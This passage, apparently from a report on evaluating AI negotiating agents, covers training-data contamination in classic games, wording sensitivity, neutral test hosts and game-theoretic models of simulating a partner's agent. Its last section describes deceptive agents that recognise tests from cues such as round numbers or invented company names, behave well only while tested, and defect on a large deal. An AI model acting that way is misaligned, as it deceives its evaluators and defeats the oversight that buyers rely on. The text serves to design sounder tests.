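A language model may also face agents that work in other ways. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which nine models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families join a market with agents that rely on rules, search or optimisation. Ordinary code checks whether each offer is legal, and a model that repeatedly takes longer than 90 seconds to answer forfeits the day. A similar check would have stopped Liang and Xu's weakest models from signing contracts that lost money.

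### Famous games and changed wording

A language model may score well in a famous game by repeating a published answer instead of working out what to do. Concordia's reality show uses the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), an early test of GPT and Claude models, uses a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. Textbooks and websites explain these games in detail, and language models learn from such texts. Evaluators call the presence of test material in training data contamination.

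An evaluator can check whether a model is repeating the textbook answer by changing the payoffs. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose the evaluator keeps the story but gives both players 2 points when only one defects. Each player now earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so a model that still defects is probably repeating the textbook answer.

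Training on the same texts can also make agents from different developers look better at cooperating than they are. Two companies' models may coordinate perfectly in a famous game because both have learned the same advice about it. This shared convention could help them in deployment, but it may not extend to a contract that nobody has written about. Secret scenarios like Concordia's are a better test until someone publishes them, after which developers may train later models on them. Generating new games for every test stays useful for longer, although the new games may differ from familiar ones only in their names and numbers.

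Behaviour can also depend on details that don't affect the payoffs. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the order in which offers arrived strongly affected which one the agent accepted. In Concordia, several teams reported that their agents did much better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which placed similar problems in other times and places. But the final also introduced new characters, so the fall in scores can't be attributed to wording alone.

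To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator should keep the game and the other agent fixed. If $W$ is a set of descriptions of the same game $G$, and $\pi_w$ is the agent's policy when it reads description $w$, the spread in its results is

$$\max_{w \in W} U_G(\pi_w, \sigma) - \min_{w \in W} U_G(\pi_w, \sigma).$$

Suppose the retailer's buyer earns 600 dollars from a firm seller when its instructions describe a negotiation, but makes the hard claim and earns nothing when the instructions describe a contest. The spread is 600 dollars, and a test that uses only one description would miss it.

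A developer could reduce the spread by rewording every contract many times during training. The developer could also give each copy of the agent its own description, as in Other-Play, so that the copies can't rely on shared phrases. But the agent shouldn't ignore wording altogether. If both sides' documents describe an even split as standard practice, the buyer can use that to help predict what the seller will accept.

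### Shared simulators

Testing with the supplier's actual agent would remove much of the guesswork about partners. In the 2020 discussion, Kokotajlo doubted that rivals would give each other copies of their agents. They don't need to if a neutral host runs the tests. Entrants at MIT and in Concordia gave their instructions or code to the organisers, who ran all the encounters.

*Magentic Marketplace* shows how developers could reveal even less. Agents connect to the market over a network, register, look up which actions it allows, and then send messages, offers or payments. Developers don't need to disclose whether an agent is a language model or a set of rules, so they could keep the model and private instructions on their own computers.

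Even so, a rival could look for an agent's weaknesses by playing it many times, as KataGo's adversary did. A host could limit the number of encounters or report only total scores, but this would also make honest testing less informative. The supplier would have to connect the agent it uses, rather than a more agreeable version.

### When simulating the other agent helps

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses whether two sides gain if one can simulate the other's agent before dealing with it. In its example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it 100,000 dollars for an investment. The table gives profits in thousands of dollars.

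| Alice's profit, Bob's profit | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the robot, Bob earns more when it defects. She therefore walks out, and both earn nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay 2 for a simulation that predicts exactly what the robot will do. If Bob always sent a cooperative robot, Alice would trust it without simulating, and Bob would be tempted to send one that defects. In equilibrium, both randomise. Let $q$ be the probability that the robot defects. Blind trust earns Alice $20 - 120q$ on average, and simulating earns her $18 - 20q$, because she can walk out when the simulation predicts a defection. The two are equal at $q = 0.02$. Alice trusts blindly a fifth of the time, so that a defecting robot earns Bob 20 on average, the same as a cooperative one. Alice averages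 17.6 and Bob 20, so both do better than without simulation.

The result changes if the robot makes random choices that Alice can't predict. A simulation then reveals only the probability $p$ that the robot will cooperate. Once Alice has paid the fee, she trusts the robot as long as

$$20p - 100(1-p) \ge 0,$$

which means that $p$ is at least 5/6. Bob therefore has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often than that. But at 5/6, trusting the robot earns Alice nothing on average, so she can't recover the fee. She stops simulating, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk out.

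This version fits language models better, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Repeated test conversations can show how often a model accepts an offer, but not what it will do next time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning only the probabilities never helps in games where the simulated agent can react to the simulator's move. A seller's agent normally reads the buyer's offer before answering, so this result applies to much ordinary bargaining.

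Simulation can still help if Alice has a third option. Suppose she can protect part of her money without the robot noticing. This partial trust earns both sides 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. Alice now prefers full trust only if

$$20p - 100(1-p) \ge 10p - 25(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is at least about 88 percent. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason to send a robot that cooperates this often. Alice then averages 5.9 before the fee, which makes the simulation worth buying. In equilibrium, Bob still sends a robot that always defects 8 percent of the time, and Alice simulates in 31 percent of cases. She averages 3.4 and he averages 17.2. A retailer that pays in advance could create a similar option by secretly insuring part of the payment.

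Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation also helps in two other kinds of game. In the first, players must coordinate as well as trust each other. In the second, the simulated player cooperates only if it can keep some of its choices private, and revealing the probabilities of its actions works better than revealing the exact actions. They also prove that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game.

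### Secrecy, updates and agents that recognise tests

The other side can make simulation harder or easier. Kovařík and colleagues note that a hostile Bob could make his robot hard to analyse, while a Bob who wants Alice's trust could simplify it or pay part of her simulation costs. A supplier's refusal to allow tests is therefore a warning sign, but only a weak one, since an honest supplier may also want to hide its lowest price.

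Even with access, Alice needs many trials to estimate a probability. She needs more than 500 test runs to tell a robot that cooperates 83 percent of the time from one that cooperates 88 percent of the time and keep the chance of mistaking either for the other to about 5 percent. Detecting rare failures takes far more trials. An agent that breaks its agreements once in a thousand deals has a 37 percent chance of passing a thousand tests in a row.

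Updates make test results out of date. Suppose Alice pays 2 to test a robot and finds that it always cooperates, but with probability $u$ Bob replaces it with a defecting version before the deal. Trusting it then earns her $18 - 120u$ on average after the fee, which is positive only if $u$ is below 15 percent. Bob could promise to use the same version until the contract is signed, but Alice would need a way to verify this.

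The formal model also assumes that the robot behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality. A language-model agent may recognise a test from round numbers, an invented company name or the lack of an order history, and behave better as a result. Suppose one agent in ten is deceptive, honest agents pass every test, and deceptive agents pass only the tests they recognise. If a deceptive agent has a 90 percent chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, ten passes lower the chance that an agent is deceptive from 10 percent to 3.7 percent. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, ten passes lower that chance only to 9.1 percent.

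The retailer can make tests harder to recognise by copying the details of past orders or by placing small real orders as tests. A real order contains no clue that it is a test. But a deceptive agent doesn't need to recognise tests if it behaves well on every small order and waits for a large one.
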